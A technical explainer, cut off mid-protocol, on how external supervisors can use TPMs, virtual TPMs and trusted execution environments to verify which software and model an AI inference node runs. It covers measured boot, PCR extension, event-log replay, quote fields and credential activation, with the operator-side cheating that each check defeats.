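# Attestation of AI compute nodes with virtual TPMs and trusted execution environments

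## What a supervisor needs to know about a compute node

Remote attestation lets a computer prove its state to someone who cannot inspect it. A protected component keeps cryptographic fingerprints of the software that the machine loads and signs them with a key that it never releases. A remote party then compares them with the fingerprints of the software it expects. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document usually cited as RFC 9334, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. It lists uses ranging from keeping compromised devices off a company network to releasing a secret machine-learning model only to a device that can protect it. In AI oversight, attestation can let a supervisor rely less on an operator's word about what a server runs.

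The example used throughout is a node, a single server in an AI cluster, with eight graphics processors (GPUs). *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE, describes this configuration as common in AI training and inference. The operator runs the node and has administrator access to it, and usually physical access as well. The operator states that the node runs an approved inference stack, meaning the programs and files that load a trained model and answer users' requests. A supervisor outside the company, such as an auditor or a regulator, wants to check this.

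The stack varies, but *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a deployment that is a good model for the example. The bottom layer is a virtual machine image. Containers (packaged programs) run inside the virtual machine with fixed startup commands and storage access. vLLM, an open-source program that serves language models, starts only after a checking program confirms that the GPUs are in their protected mode. A loader compares the model's weights, tokenizer and configuration with expected values before vLLM may use them. A change to any part of this stack could matter to the supervisor, such as different weights, a container without its safety filter, or a startup script that skips the GPU check.

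### Why the node's own logs cannot settle the question

An operator's logs are useful to a supervisor for many purposes, but they cannot prove which model a node is running. Suppose the operator replaces the approved model with an unreviewed one and changes one line of code so that the log still records the approved model's name. The log is then complete and well formed, but wrong. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) examines the same problem in signed records of what AI agents do. Every field in such a record comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt, and the signature shows only that the record was signed with a key held by that software. Linking the entries cryptographically makes later edits detectable, but it does not reveal whether an entry was false when it was written.

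A compute node can misreport its state even when its operator is honest. *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era* (Rogers, 2026) describes intruders who alter the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and so change what the system reports to every monitoring tool that runs on top of it. A supervisor who logs in and types the commands personally gains little, because the same kernel produces the output. Rogers heads a company that sells checks against such attacks, so there is reason to be cautious about his view of how urgent they are, but the mechanism is not in dispute.

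*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls server-side logs self-certifying for this reason. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which shows a regulator what happened, from verification, which shows whether the monitoring report is true.

The idea of using hardware for that verification in AI oversight goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). It called for AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that others can test against evidence and argument, and listed remote attestation among the ways to support them. A customer could check, for example, that a cloud service was not running a weaker model than advertised. At the time, secure enclaves, the isolated areas of a processor that such checks often rely on, existed on ordinary processors but not on specialised AI accelerators, so the paper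 recommended that industry and academia develop them for accelerators. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs now have a confidential computing mode, but *Beyond Training* found that neither Google's Vertex AI inference service nor Amazon's Bedrock exposed attested inference to customers through its programming interface.

### Hash, signature, certificate chain and nonce

Attestation depends on four cryptographic tools. We can see why it needs all four by asking at each step how the operator of the example node could still cheat.

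A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A measurement is a hash of a piece of software or configuration, taken before the machine uses it. It lets a supervisor compare 32 bytes instead of model weights, which Spina and colleagues note can exceed 100 gigabytes. But the operator also knows the hash of the approved stack and can send it from a node that runs something else.

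A digital signature ties the string to the holder of a key. The holder keeps a private key $sk$ secret and can give the matching public key $pk$ to anyone. To sign a message $m$, the holder computes $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$. Anyone with the public key can then run $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which fails if either the message or the signature has changed. If $sk$ sits in a component that signs only genuine measurements, the operator can no longer invent them. But the operator can still generate a new key pair on a laptop, sign the approved hash with it, and present the public key as the node's.

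The supervisor therefore needs a certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The manufacturer of a chip certifies the chip's key, often through an intermediate key, and the chain ends at the manufacturer's root key, whose public half the checking party has stored in advance. That party verifies each signature up to the root and, as Birkholz and colleagues add, also checks that no certificate in the chain has been revoked. Spina and colleagues call such a chain silicon-rooted when no cloud provider or other service stands between the chip and the person who relies on it. The key on the laptop has no such chain. With a chain, the supervisor has to trust the manufacturer, so Sokolov is right that hardware attestation changes who must be trusted but doesn't remove the need for trust.

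There remains the old answer. The operator could run the approved stack on Monday, save the signed measurements, install something else on Tuesday and send Monday's answer on Friday. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted. The component signs it together with the measurements $M$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\; n \,\|\, M)$$

where $n$ is the nonce and $\|$ means that one string follows the other. Monday's answer contains the wrong $n$, so it fails.

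Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce dates only the signature, and that the machine may have taken the measurements long before signing. If the example node started three weeks ago, a signature made this minute can cover hashes that are three weeks old.

### What a TPM, a virtual TPM and a TEE contribute

All of this assumes that the software being measured cannot tamper with the component that collects and signs the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues make it a condition of the architecture that the two are isolated enough to prevent the software from forging evidence about itself. The example node can get this isolation from several sources.

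A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), often a separate chip, stores measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), which software can extend with new measurements but cannot set to a value of its choice. On request, the TPM signs selected PCR values with a key it does not release, producing a signed statement called a quote. The TPM depends on the firmware and boot programs to send it the right hashes because it does not inspect the node's software itself.

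A virtual TPM (vTPM) does the same job in software for one virtual machine, which is convenient on a server that runs many virtual machines. But because the vTPM is a program, its quotes are only as trustworthy as whatever protects its memory and keys.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose memory the host's software cannot read or modify. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), this applies even to the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. Phones use TEEs for fingerprints and keys, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) mentions. On a server, a TEE can hold a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential VM. The processor measures what it loads into the TEE at launch and signs a TEE report. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without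 Exposing the Model* (2026), the signing key has a certificate chain that leads back to the CPU's manufacturer.

### One exchange through the roles of RFC 9334

Birkholz and colleagues describe attestation in terms of roles and don't specify which products or companies fill them. In the example node, the main roles are filled as follows.

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The node, with its TPM or vTPM, its CPUs and its GPUs |
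| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The manufacturers of the chips, through their certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should give | Whoever builds or approves the inference stack |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a signed verdict, the attestation result | A service that the supervisor trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the verdict to make a decision | The supervisor |

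Before anything happens, the verifier has the manufacturers' root keys and the reference values for the approved stack. One check of the node then runs like this:

1. The supervisor asks the verifier for a nonce and passes it to the node.
2. The node's protected components sign their measurements together with the nonce. The node returns this evidence: the quotes, the TEE reports and the event log, which lists the individual measurements behind the PCR values.
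3. The supervisor forwards the evidence to the verifier without interpreting it.
4. The verifier checks the nonce, the signatures and the certificate chains, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier signs an attestation result and returns it.
6. The supervisor applies a rule of his or her own, such as leaving the node in service, asking for an explanation or withdrawing a permission.

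The verifier also limits how long an answer may take. It sends the nonce at time $t_s$, appraises the evidence at time $t_a$, and accepts the evidence only if $t_a - t_s$ is below a threshold fixed in advance.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* describes a similar check for an auditor or a court that has a particular answer from a model. The auditor verifies the TPM's certificate chain, the signature on the quote, the PCR values, and the hash of the model's weights against the list the model's vendor has published. To check that single answer as well as the state of the node, the auditor then hashes the answer's text and compares that hash with the one on the certificate.

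Sokolov tried the main checks on a software-emulated TPM, with a stand-in hash for the model in one register. The correct state with a fresh nonce passed. When he put in a different model hash, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched its reference value. An old quote sent in reply to a new nonce failed, and so did a forged record of an agent's action presented with a genuine quote. Because the TPM was emulated and the model was only a hash, the experiment supports the logic of the protocol but doesn't show how well real hardware resists attack by an operator.

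RFC 9334 calls the exchange above the background-check model, after an employer who asks a former employer about a candidate. In the RFC's passport model, the node sends the evidence directly to the verifier, receives the signed result and can show it to any number of supervisors. The supervisors then don't have to forward evidence, but a node can keep a result and present it later, so the supervisor has to check how old the result is.

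The architecture lets one party fill several roles, but if the operator runs the verifier or alone decides the reference values, the supervisor must still take the operator's word. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body that publishes the TPM specifications, warns that a verifier has no effect on security if nobody looks at its results.

The example node is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device rather than a single attester. One part gathers evidence from the others, and the verifier has to appraise every part. Large models also run across many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that trusted output from one chip might not give auditors enough information.

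### Genuine hardware, approved software, good behaviour

When the operator says that the node runs the approved stack, a listener may hear three claims: the hardware is genuine, the software is the approved software, and the software behaves well. Attestation addresses the first two.

A signature that chains to the manufacturer shows that a genuine chip of a certain kind signed the answer, but not that the chip is in the node under supervision. Birkholz and colleagues describe a company that wants to allow only its own laptops on its network. It cannot use the manufacturer's endorsement alone to distinguish them from other healthy laptops made by the same manufacturer. Likewise, the supervisor of the example node needs a record of which keys belong to which machine. Without one, the operator could answer from a well-kept server somewhere else.

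The evidence that a node is running approved software is a match between its measurements and reference values, and that evidence can be no better than the reference values. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) shows that when the software is proprietary, the verifier cannot compute the expected hash from source code. It can confirm only that something with a given hash is running, and it has to trust whoever supplied the hash. The Trusted Computing Group similarly argues that a software hash is meaningful only after something like an audit of the code behind it.

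Attestation does not prove that a node's software behaves well. It proves "code identity, not benignity", in the words of *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, and *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a TEE will faithfully execute whatever code it receives. If the approved model gives dangerous answers to a kind of prompt that nobody tested, the example node will still match every reference value.

Evidence about a model's behaviour has to come from testing, but attestation can link the tests to the node. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading a model's weights into a TEE together with a safety benchmark, then publishing the score with a proof that binds it to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the test data. A supervisor who later finds the same weight hash on the node knows that the score belongs to that model. Imamura extends the approach to source code that the owner will not disclose.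 One attested process links the source to the finished program, and another links the same source to the verdicts of automated audits. Both proposals give the supervisor results on particular tests, which are useful but don't show how the model will act on all inputs.

Spina and colleagues include behaviour in their framework as a runtime layer above the layers for platform and software image, with checks every 60 seconds by default. Their notion of behaviour is narrower than a supervisor of AI might hope. The checks cover signs such as altered kernel structures, unexpected processes and connections to unlisted addresses, and they concede in the draft that an attacker who stays within the expected profile will not trigger them.

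## How a measured boot fills the PCRs

A TPM can sign only the hashes it has received, and it receives most of them while the node starts. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. If every program in the chain does this, the PCRs hold a compressed record of what the machine loaded during boot once the operating system is running.

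The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) sets the rules for the early stages, and the group still lists it as the latest version. It is written for PCs, but the Dell server boot log discussed below follows much the same layout.

### A boot in order

Firmware is the software on the motherboard that starts the machine. On current servers it usually follows a standard called UEFI, which sets out how firmware loads drivers and starts an operating system. The example node boots in five steps:

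1. The processor comes out of reset and runs a small first piece of firmware. This code measures the rest of the firmware into PCR 0 and starts it.
2. The firmware measures its settings into PCR 1, including the order in which it tries the devices that it can boot from.
3. The firmware loads drivers from add-in cards, such as network adapters. It measures each driver into PCR 2 before starting it. The drivers' settings go into PCR 3.
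4. The firmware measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, into PCR 4 and starts it.
5. The bootloader measures the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line, and then starts the kernel. The initial file system, or initrd, is a small set of files that the kernel needs before it can open the main disk. The command line is a string of options for the kernel.

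The command line needs measuring because it can point an approved kernel to a different disk or switch off a security feature.

At every step, the running program must measure the next one before starting it. The firmware measures the bootloader, so an altered bootloader's real hash is in the TPM before it runs. If the bootloader measured itself, an altered one could send the approved hash instead.

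The firmware profile covers this chain only as far as the bootloader. GRUB, a widely used Linux bootloader, continues the chain into the operating system, according to *Other Trusted Boot chains* by TianoCore, the community that maintains the open-source UEFI firmware EDK II. But the Trusted Computing Group places no requirements on bootloaders, and a bootloader that starts a kernel without measuring it breaks the chain. PCR 4 still contains that bootloader's hash, so a verifier that knows how the bootloader behaves can detect the break.

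### The extend operation

To extend a PCR, software sends the TPM a measurement $m$. The TPM then replaces the contents of the register with a hash of the old contents followed by the measurement:

$$\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256. Suppose that the node measures three programs, $A$, $B$ and $C$, into one register, and that their hashes are $a$, $b$ and $c$. The register normally starts as a string of zeros, written $0$ below, and takes these values in turn:

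$$P_1 = H(0 \,\|\, a), \qquad P_2 = H(P_1 \,\|\, b), \qquad P_3 = H(P_2 \,\|\, c)$$

A SHA-256 PCR stays 32 bytes long however many measurements go into it, so a TPM with 24 PCRs can cover a boot with far more than 24 components.

The order of the measurements affects the result. Measuring $A$ before $B$ gives $H(H(0 \,\|\, a) \,\|\, b)$, while measuring $B$ before $A$ gives $H(H(0 \,\|\, b) \,\|\, a)$. The Trusted Computing Group notes that moving a card to another slot may change the order in which the firmware measures the drivers. PCR 2 would then have a new value even though every driver is the same.

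Suppose the operator replaces $B$ with an altered program $B'$, whose hash is $b'$. The second value becomes $P_2' = H(P_1 \,\|\, b')$ and the third becomes $P_3' = H(P_2' \,\|\, c)$. The final value differs from $P_3$ even though $C$ has not changed, because each value is computed from the previous one.

$B'$ might try to cover its tracks once it is running. It may know the approved value $P_2$, but the register already holds $P_2'$ and the TPM has no command for going back a step. All that $B'$ can do is extend the register again with some value $x$ of its choice, so it needs an $x$ for which

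$$H(P_2' \,\|\, x) = P_2$$

Nobody knows a practical way to find such an $x$ for SHA-256.

The remaining way to remove a measurement is to reset the register. PCRs 0 to 15 return to their starting values only when the whole platform resets. The profile forbids resetting the TPM without also resetting the processor, which must then restart in the code that takes the first measurement. Otherwise, an attacker could reset the TPM while the altered software kept running, then send the TPM the hashes of an approved boot.

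The same trick could work on a PCR that the firmware never filled. A TPM can keep several sets of PCRs, called banks, one for each hash function it supports. The firmware has to extend its measurements into every active bank, since later software could otherwise fill an empty one with arbitrary hashes.

### Replaying the event log

A PCR value is only a 32-byte hash, so an unexpected value shows that something changed but not what. The firmware therefore also records each measurement in the event log. Each entry contains the PCR number, the event type, the hash and some descriptive data, such as the device from which the firmware loaded a driver. Linux makes this log available as a binary file under /sys/kernel/security/tpm0, as strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows.

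To replay the log, the verifier takes the entries for one PCR in order and repeats the TPM's calculation. For the three programs above, it computes $H(H(H(0 \,\|\, a) \,\|\, b) \,\|\, c)$ and compares the result with the value that the TPM reports.

The log is unsigned and sits in ordinary memory, so the operator can edit it. Suppose the node ran $B'$ and the operator changes $b'$ to $b$ in the log. The replay then gives $P_3$, but the TPM holds and signs $P_3'$. Deleting, adding or reordering measurements fails for the same reason. To avoid a mismatch, the operator would need a second list of measurements that produces the same final value, which would mean breaking the hash function. Once the replay matches a signed PCR, the verifier knows that the hashes in the log are the ones the TPM received, in the same order.

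The match covers the descriptions next to the hashes for only some log entries. For a Secure Boot setting, the logged hash is computed from the descriptive data, so the verifier can recompute it and confirm the setting. For a driver or a bootloader, the hash is computed from the program, while the description gives details such as the program's location and its address in memory. An operator could change that description without affecting the replay, so the verifier has to recognise the program by its hash.

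A replay can also fail on an honest node. Some log entries carry information for the verifier that never went into a PCR, and the replay has to skip them. PCR 0 starts from a value ending in 4, instead of all zeros, if hardware measured the first firmware code, and a log entry records this. The firmware may also make measurements after the operating system has fetched its copy of the log. The profile requires a second table for these entries, and a verifier that ignores it will compute the wrong value.

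Linux adds its own logs. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list of common practice compiled by Linux developers, shows that some registers, including PCR 11, receive measurements both before and after the kernel starts, with the later ones logged in a separate file. Dasharo, a firmware project, cautions that failing to reconstruct a PCR doesn't necessarily mean the firmware is at fault, because programs started by the firmware also make measurements.

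### PCRs 0 to 11 on a Dell server

Separate PCRs mainly help with sealing, in which a TPM releases a secret only while chosen PCRs have particular values. The TPM does not use the log to decide whether to release the secret, so it helps to keep measurements of the motherboard's firmware in different PCRs from those of, say, the drivers on add-in cards. Attestation alone would need only a few PCRs, the Trusted Computing Group explains, since the verifier could read everything else from the log.

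NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation*, part of the documentation for its Infra Controller, describes a real log from a Dell server, register by register. The controller sets up and manages servers in a data centre. It first boots each server into a small discovery system, whose boot file is scout.efi. The table compares this log with the usual contents of each register, which come from the firmware profile for PCRs 0 to 7 and from the UAPI Group's list for PCRs 8 to 11.

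| PCR | Usual contents | Dell server log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware from the motherboard's manufacturer | First measuring code and its version, other firmware, a separator |
| 1 | Firmware settings and boot order | Boot order, boot entries, device table, memory-encryption settings |
| 2 | Drivers and programs from add-in cards | 29 drivers |
| 3 | Settings for the drivers in PCR 2 | A separator only |
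| 4 | Bootloader and boot attempts | Dell's System_Services.efi, scout.efi, call and return events |
| 5 | Bootloader settings and partition table | A separator and two events for the handover to the operating system |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses | A separator only |
| 7 | Secure Boot settings | Secure Boot off, its keys and lists, DMA protection off |
| 8 | GRUB's commands and the kernel command line | The name scout.efi and a separator |
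| 9 | Files that GRUB reads, including the kernel; initial file systems | Event tags for load options and the initial file system |
| 10 | File measurements by the running kernel | A marker, "s", and a separator |
| 11 | Parts of a unified kernel image; boot phases | Kernel, initial file system, command line, version information |

A separator is a fixed value that the firmware extends into each of PCRs 0 to 7 before it first tries to boot an operating system. It marks the end of the firmware's stage, so later software cannot pass off its measurements as the firmware's. If the firmware could not make a required measurement, it extends a different fixed value to signal the error to the verifier.

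The Dell server measured only the separator into PCRs 3 and 6. Both registers have the value $H(0 \,\|\, s)$, where $s$ is the hash of the separator, and so does the same register on any other machine that measured only that separator into it. A supervisor therefore learns almost nothing about the software on the node from a match in PCRs 3 and 6.

PCR 4 can record more than one program. The Dell log lists System_Services.efi as well as scout.efi, and a verifier that searched only for scout.efi would miss System_Services.efi. A verifier also has to account for boot attempts that seem to have failed because, according to the Trusted Computing Group, malicious code that ran first could add later events that make it look as though it had never run. The code cannot erase its own hash, so a verifier that accounts for every program in PCR 4 will still find it.

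The discovery system's kernel is measured into PCR 11 because the server boots a unified kernel image, a single file that contains the kernel, the initial file system and the command line. The UAPI Group recommends PCR 11 for tying a policy to a particular kernel image, since its value depends on the fixed contents of the file and is easy to predict. On a server that boots with GRUB, the supervisor would look for the kernel in PCR 9 and the command line in PCR 8. The marker in PCR 10 doesn't show whether the Dell server's kernel measured any files after it started, since Linux records those measurements in a different log.

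Other platforms depart from the table even in the lower registers. EDK II follows the profile's assignment of PCRs 0 to 7, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, but coreboot, another open-source firmware, uses PCR 2 for its own boot stages and PCR 3 for data that can change at runtime. The profile forbids serial numbers in PCR 1 because they would give identical machines different values, but the UAPI Group reports that PCR 1 typically contains them. A verifier should therefore read a log from each model of server before deciding what that model's registers mean.

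NVIDIA uses the measurements in this log to check that the discovery system has not changed between boots, mainly when a server joins the pool and when a customer returns it. They contain no evidence about what the customer ran in between. A supervisor of the example node would need the log from the boot that led to the inference stack.

Measured boot can also miss firmware outside UEFI, and NVIDIA says it is unsuitable for tracking changes to that firmware. The firmware profile recommends, but does not yet require, measuring the firmware of add-in devices that can report it. Some of these devices can also receive new firmware while the operating system is running, and PCRs 2 and 3 then reflect the old version until the next boot.

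### Secure Boot blocks and measured boot records

Secure Boot is a UEFI feature that controls which programs may start. The firmware keeps a list of trusted keys and hashes, called db, and a list of forbidden ones, called dbx. Before it starts a driver or a bootloader, it checks the program against both lists and does not run it if it fails the check. Two other settings, PK and KEK, hold the keys that control changes to the lists.

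Measured boot records the software that a node loads but doesn't block any of it. If the operator installs an unapproved bootloader on the example node and Secure Boot is off, the firmware measures the bootloader into PCR 4 and then starts it. The node works normally, and the bootloader goes unnoticed until a verifier checks PCR 4.

Secure Boot alone gives a supervisor outside the company little protection against the operator, who may be able to turn it off or add a new key to db. But either change would show up in PCR 7, where the firmware measures the state of Secure Boot, the keys and both lists. The firmware also measures the db entry it used to approve a program, so the log shows which key or hash let the bootloader run. It need not measure programs that Secure Boot refused, so someone may have tried to run one without the attempt appearing in the log.

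PCR 7 cannot replace the hashes of the programs, because one key can sign many programs, including old versions with known flaws. If an operator goes back to an older bootloader that is signed with the same key and not listed in dbx, PCR 7 can stay the same while PCR 4 changes.

In the Dell log, the SecureBoot variable is 0x00, so Secure Boot was off and the firmware would have started an unsigned bootloader. The log still contains the hashes of scout.efi and its kernel, so a verifier could recognise the approved discovery system. Secure Boot would have blocked an unsigned bootloader on the server itself, even if nobody was checking the measurements.

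PCR 7 of the same server also records that DMA protection was off. Direct memory access (DMA) lets a card read and write the server's memory without going through the processor, and the protection restricts which parts of memory a card can reach. Without it, a malicious card could alter a program after the firmware had measured it but before it ran, and the PCR would still contain the hash of the approved version.

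### The first measuring code

Nothing measures the first code in the chain before it runs. The Trusted Computing Group calls this code the core root of trust for measurement and describes it as implicitly trusted. It has to be a part of the firmware that can be changed only by means the manufacturer controls.

The first code to run may measure itself into PCR 0, as it evidently did on some machines whose logs list its contents, but this gives no protection if someone has replaced that code. If the operator of the example node manages to install different initial firmware, the replacement can send the TPM the hash of the original, followed by the hashes of all the approved firmware, drivers, bootloader and kernel, and then start different software. Every PCR matches, the log replays correctly and the TPM signs the result, because it cannot check the hashes it receives against the code that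 actually runs.

On some platforms, hardware measures the first firmware code before it runs, so replacing that code changes PCR 0. The supervisor still has to trust this hardware, but an operator may find it harder to alter than a firmware chip on the motherboard. The difficulty depends on the product. The firmware profile specifies what the first code must do but deliberately leaves the strength of that code's protection out of scope.

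The first code also has to handle a TPM that fails to start properly. If the code continued booting, a later program might start the TPM and fill the empty registers with false measurements. The profile therefore requires the first code to cut off access to the TPM until the next power cycle, or to reboot or disable the machine. The exception is a TPM in a failure state in which it rejects most commands. If the owner turns measurements off, the firmware must disable the TPM. If the firmware hides the TPM from the operating system, it must first extend separators into PCRs 0 to 7 so that later software does not find them empty.

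In a virtual machine, the boot begins with virtual firmware and the measurements go to a vTPM. Edgeless Systems' *Hardware attestation* describes this arrangement for Continuum, a system that runs AI inference in confidential VMs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure's firmware fills PCRs 0 to 3. PCR 4 covers Continuum's bootloader, the kernel, the initial file system and the command line. Azure makes some of these measurements and the bootloader makes the others. PCR 6, which held only a separator on the Dell server, contains an identifier unique to the virtual machine.

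Virtual machine firmware does not always extend the PCRs with the separators that UEFI machines should have. On Linux, a component of systemd, the software that starts and manages other services, can extend PCRs 0 to 7 and several others with the word "os-separator" when the TPM becomes available. This keeps later measurements distinct from the firmware's, but it does not verify anything that happened earlier. For Continuum, the firmware that runs in that earlier stage is closed-source and controlled by the cloud provider, so users can compare some of its measurements with values seen before but cannot reproduce them from source code.

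## How a TPM or virtual TPM signs the PCR values

After the example node has booted, the supervisor needs its PCR values in a form that the operator cannot change undetected. The node runs TPM2_Quote, a command that makes the TPM sign selected PCR values with an attestation key (AK), which the TPM does not release. The operator controls the software that sends the command and passes on the answer, so the verifier has to check more than the signature.

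### The fields of a quote

The quote command takes a key, a signature scheme, data chosen by the caller and a list of PCRs, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025). The TPM returns a signature and the data structure it signed. The docs.rs documentation page *TPMS_ATTEST* lists the structure's fields. In a quote, the last field has two parts, shown here as separate rows.

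| Field | Contents | What the verifier can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| magic | A fixed value that marks data generated inside a TPM | A false quote that the operator wrote and had the TPM sign |
| type | A code that means "quote" | Some other signed TPM statement in place of a quote |
| qualifiedSigner | An identifier for the signing key and the keys above it | A signature from a different key |
| extraData | The verifier's nonce | An old quote |
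| clockInfo | A clock, two restart counters and a flag | A hidden reboot between two quotes |
| firmwareVersion | The version of the TPM's own firmware | Firmware with known flaws, if the TPM is honest |
| pcrSelect | The PCRs and banks that the quote covers | A quote that leaves out an important register |
| pcrDigest | One hash over the selected PCR values | PCR values or a log that the operator has edited |

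The magic value lets a verifier distinguish a genuine quote from a false one that the operator wrote, with approved PCR values and the right nonce, and asked the TPM to sign as ordinary data. An attestation key is a restricted key, which signs outside data only with a ticket from the TPM. The TPM issues the ticket after hashing the data itself, and only if the data do not start with the magic value. Every genuine quote starts with that value, so the TPM will not sign an exact imitation. The verifier must also check for the value, because the TPM could sign a false quote that left it out. Yubico's *Source code for fido2.attestation.tpm*, part of a program for checking login devices, rejects a TPM statement if its first four bytes are not the magic value.

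Arch Linux's *tss2_quote(1)*, the manual page for a command-line tool, lists the nonce as an optional parameter, so a quote can have a valid signature but no nonce. The signature then gives no protection against replay. A verifier must compare extraData with the nonce it sent for that check.

The verifier must also compare the list of PCRs in the quote with the list it asked for. Otherwise the operator could send a genuine, fresh quote over uninformative registers, such as PCRs 3 and 6 on the Dell server.

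The quote does not contain the PCR values themselves. Suppose that the verifier asks the example node for PCRs 0, 4, 8 and 9, which on a server that boots with GRUB cover the firmware, the bootloader, the kernel's command line and the kernel. The TPM joins the four values together and hashes them:

$$D = H(P_0 \,\|\, P_4 \,\|\, P_8 \,\|\, P_9)$$

Only $D$ goes into the quote. The node sends the PCR values and the event log separately and unsigned. As the guide *TPM2_Quote* describes, the verifier replays the log to check that it produces those PCR values, then checks that the hash of the values equals the signed $D$. If the operator has edited one of the values, the hash no longer equals $D$. If the hash matches but the log produces a different $P_8$, the TPM's record for PCR 8 is sound and the log entries for that register are wrong or incomplete.

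### Reboots between two checks

Matching quotes on Monday and Friday do not show what the node ran in between. An operator could restart the node with an unapproved stack on Tuesday and restart the approved stack on Thursday, and the PCRs would still match on both Monday and Friday.

wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO* lists four parts of the TPM's clock information: clock, resetCount, restartCount and safe. The clock counts milliseconds while the TPM has power. An ordinary reboot raises resetCount by one. If the operating system first has the TPM save its state, as it does before sleep or hibernation, the next start raises restartCount instead. The safe flag shows whether the clock may have gone back to an earlier saved value, which can happen after a sudden loss of power.

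If resetCount was 41 on Monday and is 43 on Friday, the node has rebooted at least twice, and the supervisor can ask for an explanation. If it is still 41, the verifier must also check restartCount. A start after hibernation can return the boot PCRs to their starting values and raise only restartCount, so an operator who controls the software could load another stack without raising resetCount. If neither counter has changed, the approved boot is the one already running on Monday. If restartCount has risen, the node may only have slept, but a new boot is also possible. Changing the software without restarting leaves both counters unchanged. Clearing the TPM sets the clock and both counters back to zero, so the verifier has to keep the old values and should treat any decrease in resetCount as unexplained.

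According to the Trusted Computing Group, a TPM obfuscates the clock information and firmware version when it signs with a key from its storage hierarchy, the tree of keys meant for the machine's owner. This protects privacy, since exact counters could help two services recognise the same machine. In the group's reference code, the obfuscation adds an offset that stays the same for a given key, so a verifier would still see how much the reset counter had risen, but not the true count or firmware version. An AI supervisor wants to recognise the machine, and so should ask for a key from the endorsement hierarchy, which signs these values without obfuscation.

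A TPM's firmware reports its own version number. This helps a verifier find TPMs with unmodified firmware that need an update, but if an attacker has replaced the firmware, the replacement can report the expected version. The Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) acknowledges that users previously had no cryptographic way to prove which firmware a TPM was running, and announces a way to do so. Older TPMs in a cluster may not support it.

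The signature covers the whole structure, so nobody can combine the nonce from one quote with the PCR digest from another. The verifier must reject any quote without a signature, because a TPM returns the same structure with an empty signature if the caller names no key.

Attestation keys usually rely on RSA or elliptic curves, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists version 185 of the specification, dated March 2026, as the latest. According to the group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), this version adds attestation keys that use ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and endorsement keys that use ML-KEM, a related encryption method. The group's president expects full migration to take some time.

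### The endorsement key and the attestation key

The verifier can check a quote with the public half of an AK, but it still needs evidence that the private half is in a TPM. The operator could make a key on a laptop, which does not enforce the rules for restricted keys, and use it to sign a forged quote with the right magic value.

The manufacturer's certificate covers the public half of a different key, the endorsement key (EK). Each TPM has its own EK, so the EK identifies one particular TPM. The usual kind of EK can only decrypt, so it cannot sign quotes or certificates for other keys. Signing quotes with a separate attestation key (AK) also protects ordinary users, who can use different AKs for different services so that the services cannot link their activity.

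The AK, by contrast, is easy to create, and the owner can make as many as needed. Its public area contains the public key and a list of attributes. For attestation, the attributes should show that the key is a restricted signing key and that it cannot leave the TPM in which it was created. The Trusted Computing Group requires a TPM to enforce the second property by returning an error if someone tries to duplicate a key marked as fixed to its parent, or to import one marked as fixed to its parent or its TPM.

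### Credential activation step by step

Credential activation shows that an AK is in the same TPM as a certified EK. The verifier encrypts a secret so that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it. The AK's name, $N$, is a hash of its public area, including its attributes. The exchange goes as follows.

1. The node sends the verifier its EK certificate and the AK's public area.
2. The verifier checks the certificate chain up to the TPM's manufacturer. It reads the AK's attributes, rejects the key if they are unsuitable, and computes $N$.
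3. The verifier picks a random secret $c$ and a random seed $s$. It encrypts the seed with the public half of the EK, giving $E = \mathrm{Enc}(pk_{EK}, s)$.
4. It derives an encryption key $K_1 = \mathrm{KDF}(s, N)$ from the seed and the AK's name, and a second key $K_2 = \mathrm{KDF}(s)$ from the seed alone. KDF is a function that turns secret material into keys.
5. It encrypts the secret as $C = \mathrm{Enc}(K_1, c)$ and computes a check value $T = \mathrm{HMAC}(K_2, C \,\|\, N)$. An HMAC is a hash that only someone with the key can compute. The verifier sends $E$, $C$ and $T$ to the node.
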